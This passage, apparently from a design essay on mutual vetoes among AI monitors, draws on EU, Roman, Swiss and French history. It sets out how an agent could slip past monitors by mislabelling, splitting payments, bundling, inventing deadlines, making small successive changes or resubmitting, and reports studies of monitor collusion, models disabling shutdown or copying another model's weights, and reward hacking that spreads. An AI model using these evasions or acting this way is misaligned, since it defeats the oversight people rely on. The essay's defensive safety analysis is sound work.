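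A similar dispute arose over a ban on Russian gas imports by the end of 2027. Hungary challenged the ban in court. Its main argument was that the EU had adopted a sanction as a trade measure and so avoided the need for unanimity (IENE, *Hungary Challenges EU Ban on Russian Gas at European Court of Justice*). Gaal (2026), in *Could Hungary win its case against the EU's Russian gas ban?*, reports that some legal experts thought it had a chance of winning.

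In September 2026 the General Court dismissed, for lack of jurisdiction, another case brought by Hungary, this one about using income from the frozen assets for military aid. Hromadske's *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset proceeds for Ukraine* explains that the EU had excluded Hungary from the vote because it did not count as a contributing member state. The ruling did not settle whether the exclusion was lawful, and it did not concern the December regulation.

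In all these disputes, whether Hungary had a veto depended on how someone classified the decision. Bypassing the veto may have been justified, since one government could otherwise have released the assets against the wishes of all the others. But a veto is weak protection if the proposer can choose a procedure that doesn't include it.

### How an AI agent can control the agenda

An AI agent usually has more control over its proposals than the Commission has over its own. It may write the description that the monitors read, choose when to submit it, divide the work into steps and try again after a refusal. Honest agents do all this in ordinary work, but a hijacked or misaligned agent could use the same freedom to get a harmful action approved.

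#### Framing and timing

If a company's finance monitor checks payments but not refunds, an agent that labels its own actions can avoid that monitor's veto by calling a €40,000 transfer a refund. An ordinary program should therefore decide which monitors check an action, based on what the action does. It should send any transfer out of the account to the finance monitor, whatever the agent calls it. For the same reason, the program should generate the description that monitors read from the action itself, much as Chrome's Critic judges metadata instead of web pages.

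The agent can also combine a harmful action with one the monitors want. For example, it might propose an urgent security patch together with new administrator rights for itself. If the monitors consider the unpatched flaw worse than the extra rights, they may approve both. Reviewing unrelated actions separately prevents this.

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law fixes the default and the proposer can't change it, but an AI agent sometimes can. If the agent waits until the last hour to renew an insurance policy, a refusal does much more harm, so the agent can probably get worse terms approved. Ali and colleagues observe that a proposer may also benefit from inventing a deadline. The monitors should get deadlines from a source the agent can't edit, and an auditor should look for urgent proposals that the agent could have made earlier.

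#### Splitting an action into steps

If payments above €10,000 need approval from every monitor, an agent can avoid the rule by splitting a €40,000 payment into five payments of €8,000. A limit on the total paid to one recipient each month would prevent this.

A series of small changes can also mislead monitors that see every step. The monitors that prefer caution settings of 4, 5 and 6 should never lower a setting of 5, because two of them would object. But if each monitor approves any change of half a point or less because it looks unimportant, the agent can lower the setting from 5 to 0 in ten changes, even though every monitor would have vetoed a single proposal to do so.

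This works because each approval creates a new default for the next proposal. In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt find that political proposers who take this into account sometimes change policy less than they could, because today's agreement affects what later proposers and veto players will do. An agent's modest request may therefore not be a reliable sign of what it will ask for next.

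#### Submitting an action again

Suppose a group of monitors misses 2% of bad proposals. If an agent submits a bad action twenty times and each attempt gets an independent verdict, the chance that at least one attempt passes is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

With three attempts the chance is about 6%, and with a hundred it is about 87%.

An agent with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. Repeating exactly the same action will probably work less well than this, but an agent that learns from each refusal may do better. If its chance doubled with each attempt, from 2% to 4%, 8% and 16%, it would have a 27% chance of succeeding within four attempts.

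Banning second attempts would be a mistake, because most blocked actions are good. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and three monitors with vetoes. It shows how many actions would still be blocked if the agent resubmitted each one after every refusal and the verdicts were always independent.

| Refusals in a row | Good actions still blocked | Bad actions still blocked | Share of blocked actions that are bad |
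|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,425 | 9.99 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 203 | 9.98 | 5% |
| 3 | 29 | 9.97 | 26% |
| 4 | 4 | 9.96 | 71% |

A single refusal is weak evidence that an action is bad, but four in a row are strong evidence. This supports a rule like Claude Code's, which escalates to a human after three refusals in a row. If monitors tend to repeat their mistakes, more good actions will remain blocked, and the share of blocked actions that are bad will rise more slowly with each refusal. A designer should therefore measure how this share changes before choosing how many refusals to allow.

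### When a check changes the action

A monitor also gains some control over the agenda if it can alter an action instead of only refusing it, as the evidence check in Besanson's study of stock orders does.

In one case, the authority check approved an order that totaled 31.06 at the wrong price, under a limit of 35.54. Correcting the price then raised the total to 40.02, which was over the limit, so the earlier approval was no longer valid.

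In a simulated run of 10,164 decisions, checking each order only once let through 239 orders that exceeded the agent's authority after their totals were corrected. When Besanson reran every check on the corrected orders, no action that broke a check's rules went through in any of 30 runs. Besanson set the spending limits between the wrong and corrected totals, so the experiment shows how the failure happens but not how often it would happen in a real company.

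#### The order of the checks

The sequence of two checks matters when both can alter an action. Besanson's budget check reduces the quantity if an order is too expensive. Suppose an agent with a budget of €600 orders 100 parts. The record gives a price of €5 per part, but the correct price is €10.

- If the price check runs first, it corrects the cost to €1,000. The budget check then cuts the order to 60 parts, which cost €600.
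- If the budget check runs first, it sees a cost of €500 and changes nothing. The price check then corrects the cost to €1,000, which is over budget.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the record gave a price of €20, a budget check that ran first would cut the order to 30 parts, although the company could afford 60.

Besanson tested 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets. The order of correcting the evidence and adjusting for the budget changed the result in 86 of them, and in 150 of 200 further combinations outside the original set. Besanson therefore corrects the evidence first, and recommends treating the order as part of the company's policy and recording every change to it.

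When three or more checks can alter actions, running them in a fixed order may not be enough, because a later check's change can make an earlier check's change necessary again. A pure veto with feedback, like the one in Chrome, avoids this problem.

#### When approved data become the new reference

Besanson's evidence check takes its trusted prices from records it has approved before. If it wrongly approves a plausible but false price, it may later use that price to "correct" other orders. This happened about 15 times per run in simulations of daily orders.

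Besanson tried two remedies. Waiting for three consistent records in a row before trusting a price reduced the average number of errors to 0.2 per run, and using the median of the last three prices reduced it to 1.8. Both remedies also reduced the average in a smaller simulation of weekly orders. Besanson had predicted an improvement in every run, but some of the weekly runs had no such errors to begin with, so he reports the prediction as unsupported for the weekly orders.

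### Safeguards

#### Limit attempts by task

A limit on resubmission does little if the agent can reset the count by rewording the proposal. The system should count all attempts that would have the same effect, such as paying the same recipient, including those by other agents working on the same task. Once the agent reaches the limit, a person should see every version of the proposal, since changes between versions may show that the agent was looking for a wording that would pass.

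Someone could exploit the limit by making the agent use up its attempts on an urgent task. For such tasks, the designer needs to provide a quick way to reach a person.

#### Review the whole plan

For a task with several steps, the agent should submit its plan and the result it expects before it starts. The monitors can then judge the combined effect of the steps, and afterwards check that each step matches the plan. If the agent has to change the plan, perhaps because a file is missing, the monitors should review the remaining steps together with those already taken.

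When a task is too unpredictable to plan completely, the monitors can instead approve limits, such as a maximum total cost and a list of files the agent may change.

#### Tie each approval to the exact action

An approval should apply to one specific version of an action. The system can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved recipient, amount, code or other details, and compare it with the fingerprint of what is about to run. If the two differ, every monitor should check the action again.

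Besanson's guarantee assumes that no relevant circumstances change between the final check and the action. In a busy company, another agent may spend the remaining budget during that time. The system can prevent overspending by reserving the money during the check or by checking the balance again immediately before the payment.

#### Record how the default moves

The system should keep a dated record of each change to the agent's permissions, spending limits and caution settings, including who proposed it. The monitors should compare each new proposal with a fixed reference as well as with the current setting. In the example of ten small changes, requiring a person to approve any setting more than one step from the original would stop the agent at 4 instead of 0.

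The reference also needs occasional updates. A person should make them, because an agent that could propose a new reference and get the monitors to approve it could gradually shift the reference too.

#### Let others propose

A designer can also weaken the agenda setter by allowing competing proposals. With a default of 2, the monitors would accept a proposal of either 3 or 6. If two independent agents each made a proposal and the monitors chose between the acceptable ones by majority vote, both agents would have reason to move towards 5, the middle monitor's ideal point. Every monitor would keep its veto over the winning proposal.

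This takes more resources and is unnecessary for most actions. It is most useful for lasting changes, such as new permissions, where a bad compromise becomes the default for everything that follows. It works only if the agents really compete, since two copies of the same model may make the same proposal.

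## Preventing monitors from colluding

A veto offers no protection if its holder has agreed not to use it. The Roman Republic gave vetoes to an unusually large number of officials, and its politicians got around those vetoes through such agreements as well as by cruder methods.

### How Roman politicians defeated the veto

Two consuls led Rome for one-year terms, and each could block the other's acts. The common people also elected ten tribunes to protect them. Any one tribune could block a magistrate, a bill, a decree of the Senate or another tribune, even if the other nine disagreed.

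In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to reclaim public land from people who held more than the legal limit and give it to poor citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. According to the Greek biographer Plutarch, Octavius held a lot of this land himself, and Gracchus offered to personally compensate him. When that failed, Gracchus asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office. After 17 of the 35 tribes had voted for removal, Gracchus paused the vote and begged Octavius to withdraw his veto. Octavius refused, the next tribe's vote created a majority for removing him, and the bill passed. Later that year a group of senators and their followers killed Gracchus.

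If a majority can remove an objector during a dispute, a mutual veto amounts to majority voting. Gracchus's argument for removal was that a tribune who harms the people has forfeited the office. AI developers face the same difficulty because they must be able to replace a faulty monitor. One compromise is to let the new monitor judge only new actions, while the old monitor's objection stands until someone outside the dispute reviews it.

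In 59 BC the consuls were Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus. Caesar proposed distributing land to poor citizens and to soldiers who had served under the general Pompey. Bibulus and three tribunes objected, but on the day of the vote a crowd drove Bibulus out of the forum. He spent the rest of the year at home, announcing that he was watching the sky for omens. Under religious law this should have stopped the assembly from meeting, but Caesar ignored him.

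Bibulus's veto worked only if other people chose to respect it. A monitor's veto can be stronger, because software can block any action that lacks a recorded approval from every monitor. The agent must not be able to change that software.

Caesar had a private alliance with Pompey and the rich Marcus Crassus. The biographer Suetonius reports that the three agreed that nothing should happen in public affairs that displeased any of them. This was a mutual veto, but it protected the three allies instead of the public. Pompey got land for his soldiers and approval of his arrangements in the eastern provinces, Crassus got better terms for the tax collectors he supported, and Caesar got a five-year military command. The consuls, the tribunes and the Senate formally kept all their powers, but the allies did not need to win over every official with a veto because they could intimidate those they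 had not won over.

Caesar later bought individual officials too. The historian Appian says Caesar paid Aemilius Paullus, a consul in 50 BC, 1,500 talents to stay neutral, and paid the tribune Curio more for active support. Curio then used his veto to protect Caesar's command.

### What it costs to prevent a side deal

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole studied deals of this kind inside organisations. In his model, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor, who sometimes finds evidence of how productive the worker is. The supervisor can hide the evidence but can't fake it. If the evidence would cost the worker money, the worker may pay the supervisor to keep quiet. Tirole shows that the owner loses nothing by using only contracts that make such deals pointless. Generally, the owner must pay the supervisor at least as much for evidence as the worker would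 pay to suppress it.

A mutual veto can make collusion cheaper to prevent. Suppose a fraudulent payment would bring a criminal €90,000, and human reviewers might take bribes to approve it. If there is only one reviewer, the criminal can offer nearly €90,000, so the company's reward for reporting the bribe has to be about as large. If three reviewers must all approve, the criminal can't give each of them more than €30,000, so a slightly larger reward should tempt at least one to report it. The company should pay only for reports that turn out to be true, since paying for every objection would encourage false alarms.

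*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives another reason to split supervision. If two regulators each hold part of the evidence about a firm, neither knows what the other has found, so neither knows how much its silence is worth to the firm. That makes side deals harder to arrange and cheaper for the government to prevent. The advantage shrinks if the regulators share what they know, and it disappears if they bargain with the firm as a group.

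Checks can also make officials cheaper to bribe. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) models a president who can take public money for private use. When a legislature has veto power, the president can take less. A rich elite can then get the policies it wants for a smaller bribe, because the president has less to lose by accepting it. Where the elite is well organised and can easily pay politicians, poorer voters may therefore prefer a president with fewer checks. The paper uses this to explain why voters in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia supported constitutions that strengthened the president.

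AI monitors don't take money, so these models apply only by analogy. The nearest equivalent to a bribe is rewarding a monitor in training for helping the agent finish its tasks.

### Collusion, leniency and imitation

Several AI monitors can approve the same bad action without having made any deal. It helps to distinguish three causes:

- In *agreed collusion*, monitors settle on approving something they should refuse, either with one another or with the agent.
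- In *shared leniency*, each monitor goes easy on the agent for the same reason, without any contact. This is a kind of shared-cause failure.
- In *imitation*, a monitor or agent copies a violation it has seen, although nobody asked it to.

Separating the monitors can prevent them from making a deal, but it doesn't remove leniency they all learned in training. Much of what researchers call collusion between AI systems is a mixture of deals and shared leniency.

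### Checkers that stop asking for evidence

Shi and colleagues designed a game in which two AI agents repeatedly do tasks and check each other's work. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. The logs are too long to send, so the rule requires the agents to reject all work. But in 94% of runs across ten models, the agents began to accept each other's work.

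*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the true quality of the work. Partners were right about 87% of the time, so accepting their work unread earned about 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it earned about 1.3. Agents that followed the rule kept getting feedback that they had been wrong. Many then wrote themselves notes that relaxed the rule, and acted on them.

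A penalty for accepting bad work does not easily solve this. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong acceptance costs 1 + λ. Accepting unread work still pays whenever

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At 87%, λ has to exceed about 11. In the running example, where 9,990 of 10,000 actions are good, it would have to exceed 1,996. This qualifies the advice to score each monitor against the correct answer, because when nearly all actions are good, a monitor that approves everything without reading it will almost always be correct.

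Luo and colleagues instead rewarded agents for using evidence. In their training, a correct verdict based on the full log earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1. Without the log, rejecting earns nothing and accepting always loses 1 point, even if the work turns out to be good. After this training, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without evidence fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks. The agents still accepted work when the log arrived, so they had not simply learned to refuse. The researchers trained only one model, on a game in which a program can check whether the evidence arrived, and many real actions lack such a clear test.

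#### Why it is hard to undo

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used the same game to study what happens after two agents begin accepting each other's unverified work. For each of three models, he saved 15 histories in which this had happened, then continued each one under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents still accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
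|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent was not enough to stop agents from accepting unverified work. Without rewards, the newcomer never accepted it, but the remaining agent still did in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While rewards continued, the newcomer usually began accepting it too. Even when the newcomer was a different model, both agents were accepting unverified work within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

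The most encouraging result came when Cahyono repaired the rule to let the agents send complete logs. They then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work with planted faults. Designers should therefore make sure monitors can get the evidence their instructions require.

In this game, some pairs openly agreed to relax the rule, while in others one agent relaxed it privately. GPT-6-Luna never openly agreed to do so. Its behaviour looks more like a bad habit that both agents learned from the same feedback, and a search for secret messages would not have found it.

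### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model assessing another model will protect it from shutdown. In one scenario, the model graded another AI's financial results at a fictional company. The results showed steady losses, so an honest grade would lead to a shutdown. In others, it scored the AI's answers against a pass mark or managed files that included the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Records described how well the two had worked together. The instructions did not mention protecting the other AI.

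All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown process, behaving differently when they believed nobody was watching, or copying its weights to another server. They did this even when the records described poor cooperation, and more often when the records described good cooperation. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical.

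Rates varied widely, and these are among the highest. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from the research centre behind the study, uses "peer-preservation" as a descriptive label, without claiming that the models are conscious or have genuine intent. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team doesn't know the cause. The models may have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data or applying lessons about avoiding harm too broadly, and the researchers don't rule out a real motive to preserve others. Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026) quotes their suggestion that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like "AI solidarity".

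A later replication makes solidarity among AI systems a less likely explanation. It tested five of the models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, and found the same tendency in most scenarios. It then replaced the AI under assessment with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. Across four models, protection for the human and for the AI did not differ significantly. The models may therefore be lenient because they are reluctant to harm anyone they assess, whether human or AI.

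The replication could not confirm the size of the effect. Its rates were within 10 percentage points of the original ones for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but some differed by more than 20 for Gemini 3 Flash. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because Google had changed the model. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

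Neither study tested monitors with a veto. Refusing one payment doesn't shut an agent down, so a monitor may not show the same reluctance. The risk is greater if several refusals get the agent suspended and the monitor knows this. The monitor doesn't need that information, so the designer can withhold it.

#### Leniency towards one's own work

A monitor may also judge an action too leniently because the action seems to be its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge the same action more favourably when the conversation implies that they wrote it. The bias was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer actions. The paper notes that this bias has similar consequences to collusion, although it probably has different causes and can occur in much weaker models. A designer can reduce the risk by starting a new conversation for each review and presenting the action as the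 work of an unnamed agent.

### Cheating that spreads by example

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied imitation among AI coding agents. Each task included a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. The 17 experiments covered about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6-luna.

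Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

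For a mutual veto, the most worrying experiment added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, almost all labeled "rejected", and 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. The veto kept a cheat from counting, but other agents could still learn from it.

Warnings helped if they came early. In one experiment, an honest agent sent a message naming the faulty test and the rule. The message cut cheating to 20% when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% still cheated when the record showed that it had. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

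Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the records did not mark any work as accepted. On the first task, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second task, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating did not always carry over to new work.

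The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result does not show that one developer's models are always safer.

These agents were doing tasks, not judging other agents' actions, but monitors that can read a shared history of approvals may learn from it in the same way. For example, if the history shows that other monitors approved payments without an invoice, a new monitor may take this as permission to do the same.

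### Can diverse AI systems be kept from colluding?

These experiments used models that people can still test and restart. There is much more disagreement about whether monitors could check systems far more capable than people.

Eric Drexler argued in 2022, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that collusion among very capable AI systems is avoidable. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can communicate freely, interact repeatedly and observe one another's actions. Designers can make it harder by using many different systems, giving them conflicting goals and separate information, restricting their communication, and having each one make single decisions without a memory of earlier ones. They can also arrange the work so that one defector is enough to make collusion fail.

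A mutual veto meets this last condition, because every monitor has to join in before a bad action can pass. If each monitor had an independent 80% chance of joining, all the monitors would join 33% of the time in a group of five and about 1% of the time in a group of twenty. But if the monitors reasoned so similarly that they always made the same choice, the chance of all of them joining would be 80% for a group of any size.

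Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect something closer to the second case. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a reply to proposals of this kind that doesn't name Drexler, they imagine a few children ruling a city of sociopaths. The children reward anyone who reports a plot, but this stops working once the sociopaths can seize the treasure themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think adding more AI systems mainly makes the point of failure harder to see. A monitor must be clever enough to understand the other systems' tricks, but one that clever may also betray the people it works for. They also ask what people would do after catching a system cheating if they don't know how to build one that doesn't cheat.

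Yudkowsky had argued against Drexler in 2022 that if twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, they will find a way to do it that people have not foreseen. He argued that they could predict one another's behaviour well enough to trust one another, while people could not predict theirs. Drexler replies that he claims only that some safe arrangement exists, so to refute him, critics would have to show that every arrangement fails.

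Another reader objected to Drexler's preference for large numbers, arguing that dictators often keep their inner circle small because a larger one gives a plotter more potential allies. This is a good objection when a plot needs only some of the members, as it might under majority voting, but under a mutual veto, a plot to approve a bad action needs all of them.

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepted that people might be able to keep relatively weak AI systems from cooperating, but doubted that such systems could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler thinks they could, for example by helping to design defences before anyone needs them.

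The experiments support parts of both positions. Claude's refusal to copy cheats in Vaid's study suggests that one different model can break a pattern, and erasing the agents' memory worked every time in Cahyono's study. But Cahyono also found that different models readily fell into the same habit while the rewards favoured it. Restricting communication can fail too. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages and jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

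Drexler's conditions are therefore useful for designing monitors today, but developers should test whether a system meets them. No experiment can yet show whether the conditions would hold for systems much smarter than their designers.

### Safeguards against collusion

Several safeguards follow from how collusion, leniency and imitation arise:

- Monitors should not be able to message one another or the agent.
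- Each review should start without memories of earlier reviews. If a monitor needs some history, such as a supplier's past payments, it should get the facts without the earlier verdicts.
- A monitor should not learn which model proposed the action or what an objection would mean for that model.
- Training should penalise approval without the required evidence, even when the action turns out to be harmless.
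- Rejected actions should go into a separate log that the agents can't read. Vaid suggests testing whether this stops the spread but has not done so.
- Nobody whose work the monitors check should be able to remove a monitor or change its rewards.

A monitor without memories can't notice a payment split into small parts, so an ordinary program should keep the running totals.

Telling AI systems that someone is watching them is a much weaker safeguard. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that such warnings generally reduced collusion between market agents only slightly. In one case, collusion increased significantly when an agent was told that its reasoning would be monitored.

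### What would reveal collusion

Ordinary logs may not reveal collusion, since a good agent should also get unanimous approval. An auditor can learn more from the replay test for copied verdicts by also changing other conditions, one at a time.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed collusion | Replace the other monitors and cut off communication | Objections return |
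| Shared leniency | Change the named author or the stated consequence of an objection | Verdicts change although the action is the same |
| Imitation | Hide the record of earlier actions and verdicts | Objections return |

If the monitors keep their memories during such a test, a habit formed through collusion may persist, as it did when Cahyono replaced only one agent. The auditor should therefore also test fresh copies of every monitor. Fresh copies will still have any leniency that comes from training, so the test actions should include some that people have already judged to be bad.

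Another method is to keep a reserve monitor that has no contact with the others. Suppose it checks a random 10% of approved actions and catches 90% of the bad ones it checks. It has a 9% chance of catching any one bad action that the other monitors let through. After 20 such actions, the chance that it has caught at least one is 85%, and after 50 it is 99%. A reserve monitor can therefore expose a pattern of collusion but is unlikely to prevent a disaster caused by a single action.

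#### Reading what monitors write

A monitor's written reasoning may reveal a deal, but reasoning that mentions no deal is weak evidence that there is none. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) studied nine language models that set prices in simulated markets with two or three sellers. Some accurately described keeping prices high together, without any sign that this was a problem. The paper concludes that regulators need to audit the prices themselves. The equivalent for monitors is to check which actions they approved and what those actions did.

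#### Looking inside the models

Some researchers try to detect collusion with *probes*, small programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Earlier studies reported almost perfect results, but every colluding agent in them was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested collusion detectors on agents that were told to collude but refused. One published probe distinguished the refusers from colluders no better than chance. The researchers' own version of another detector flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers.

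They then trained a probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and chosen freely whether to collude. The probe detected something about the decision, but with a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 45% of collusion attempts. If 10 of 10,000 group decisions involved collusion, it would catch four or five of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Such a probe may help an auditor decide what to examine first, but an alarm is not enough to show that a monitor colluded. Reading the public discussion was even less useful, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the group's hidden aim before the vote.

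#### Watching the whole group

Collusion that isn't visible in any single decision may be visible across many. For markets where AI agents trade, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends looking for supposedly independent sellers whose prices move together, and suspending them automatically. A company could similarly watch for monitors that start objecting much less often at the same time, or that approve one agent's actions more readily than identical actions by another.

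An automatic suspension needs a safe default, or a false alarm could stop urgent work. While people investigate, the company might send irreversible actions to a fresh set of monitors and let the agent continue with work that is easy to undo. It should save the old monitors' memories as evidence but not give them to the replacements.

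## Comparing a mutual veto with a council that votes by majority

Several bodies can share control without any of them having a veto. In a collegial executive, a government led by several people of equal rank, the members can settle disagreements by majority vote. AI monitors can also vote this way. In several of the earlier calculations, approval by two of three monitors was a better rule than a mutual veto.

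### The Swiss Federal Council

A council of seven people has governed Switzerland since 1848. Each member also runs a department, such as finance or defence. One member chairs the council as president for a year, then another takes over. The president can act alone when an urgent matter can't wait for a meeting, but otherwise has no more power than the other six.

The department responsible for a proposal circulates it in writing so the other departments can criticise it before the weekly meeting. The council can decide by majority but usually reaches consensus. By convention, all seven members then defend the decision in public, including any who opposed it. The minutes stay secret for decades, which the council says helps members compromise.

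Four members could ignore the other three, but conditions outside the council discourage this. Parliament elects each member separately for four years and can't dismiss anyone during that time, so a majority has no legal way to expel an opponent. No party currently has more than two seats, so every majority needs at least two parties. Citizens can also demand a referendum on a new law, so a party that loses in the council can appeal to the voters. A majority of Swiss voters can therefore veto a law, which no single council member can do.

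These conditions took more than a century to develop. The Radicals, who had won a civil war against the Catholic cantons, held every seat until 1891. The Social Democrats first joined in 1943, and the four main parties did not agree on a lasting division of the seats until 1959.

### Two councils that did not last

Five directors governed France from 1795 to 1799. They decided by majority, and parliament replaced one of them each year. The directors could not dissolve parliament, and parliament could not easily dismiss a director, so neither had a legal way to end a serious dispute.

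In 1797 royalists won a majority in parliament. Three directors wanted to act against them, but Lazare Carnot and François Barthélemy did not. On 4 September the three used the army to arrest Barthélemy and some royalist deputies, while Carnot escaped. Allies of the three took the empty seats. Majority voting had given the three control of the government but no right to remove their colleagues, which they were able to do because the army obeyed them.

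The Directory ended in November 1799, when two directors joined Napoleon Bonaparte's coup and a third resigned under pressure. The constitution required at least three directors for a decision, so the remaining two could not legally act.

Uruguay imitated Switzerland more deliberately. President José Batlle y Ordóñez proposed a council in 1913 because he thought a single president could more easily become a dictator. From 1919 a council shared power with a president, until the president seized full control in 1933. In 1952 a National Council of nine members replaced the presidency. The winning party always received six seats and the runner-up three. In 1958 the National Party won 49.7% of the vote and two-thirds of the council.

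The minority could therefore argue but not block anything, and the majority consisted of rival factions that did not reliably agree. During the 1960s the economy stagnated, prices rose quickly, and critics blamed the council for slow decisions. Voters chose to return to a single president, who took office in 1967. It is hard to know how much of the trouble the council caused, since Uruguay's exports were also earning less. A single president did not bring stability either. In 1973 the president dissolved parliament with the army's support, and the dictatorship that followed lasted until 1985.

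Three countries are too few to prove much about councils in general, but the differences between them are useful for designing one. If four of seven AI monitors use the same model, a single flaw in that model can decide every vote, much as one party could in Uruguay. A majority of monitors also should not be able to change or switch off the others.

### Hamilton's case against shared command

Alexander Hamilton argued against plural executives in Federalist No. 70, a March 1788 essay supporting the proposed American constitution. He listed unity first among the four ingredients of an energetic executive (CSAC's scholarly edition, *Federalist 70*, 2024). He warned that leaders who disagree may obstruct important measures in an emergency. One of his weightiest objections was that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility" (Bill of Rights Institute, *Federalist 70*),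 because each member can blame the others and the public can't tell whom to punish.

Majority voting reduces the risk of obstruction, because one dissenter can't block the others. A majority vote doesn't show who was at fault, and the Swiss council keeps its minutes secret, which makes that harder to discover. But AI monitors don't need secrecy to avoid embarrassment, so a system can record each monitor's verdict and still decide by majority.

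The best answer to Hamilton comes from his own essay. He thought disagreement was often useful in a legislature, where it encourages deliberation, and harmful mainly in the body that has to act. In the systems discussed here, a single agent still proposes and carries out the actions, while the monitors only judge them, which is closer to a legislature's work. Hamilton's warning still applies when delay is dangerous, such as when attackers already know about an unpatched flaw.

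### What a majority vote gains and loses

A majority can act despite a faulty, stubborn or corrupt member. Suppose each of seven monitors has an independent 5% chance of being controlled by an attacker who wants to stop the agent's work. If each monitor has a veto, the attacker has a 30% chance of being able to stop everything. Under majority voting, the attacker needs to control at least four monitors, and the chance of that is about 0.02%. Monitors with conflicting specialities are also less likely to block every proposal under majority voting, as they did in the veto experiment in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*.

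The designer of a council that votes by majority has to decide what happens in a tie, or use an odd number of monitors to avoid even splits like those in Yugoslavia's presidency.

A council also needs a rule for when monitors fail to respond. Suppose three out of five crash. If a majority of the remaining monitors is enough, two approvals can release an action, so an attacker may try to disable the strictest monitors. If the rule always requires three approvals, no action can be released, as in Paris in 1799. Requiring three approvals is safer wherever doing nothing is harmless.

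The main drawback of majority voting is that it can overrule a member who is right. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, observed both the benefit and the drawback in teams of AI models that discussed a problem and then voted. A member told to sabotage the team did little damage, but teams also made poor use of experts. In an exercise about surviving at sea, the researchers gave one of four members expert information, yet the team's errors were 56% larger than the expert's own. Telling the other members who the expert was did not help. They tended to propose compromises instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did worse.

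The models in that exercise are old, but stronger ones had a similar problem. On a sample from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, at least one member knew the answer to 47.5% of the questions, but the team got only 28% right. Telling the team which member had the most expertise on each question raised its score to 36%. A designer should therefore not rely on discussion to make a majority listen to a specialist.

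### A danger that only one monitor recognises

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a specialist. An AI system had a quiz task for one student, but a request expanded the task to include every student's individual records. Guards that look for planted instructions and unintended tool calls permitted the request, and checks of its format and route found nothing wrong. Only a check that compared the request with the agent's written role blocked it. If the three checks had voted, the request would have passed by two to one.

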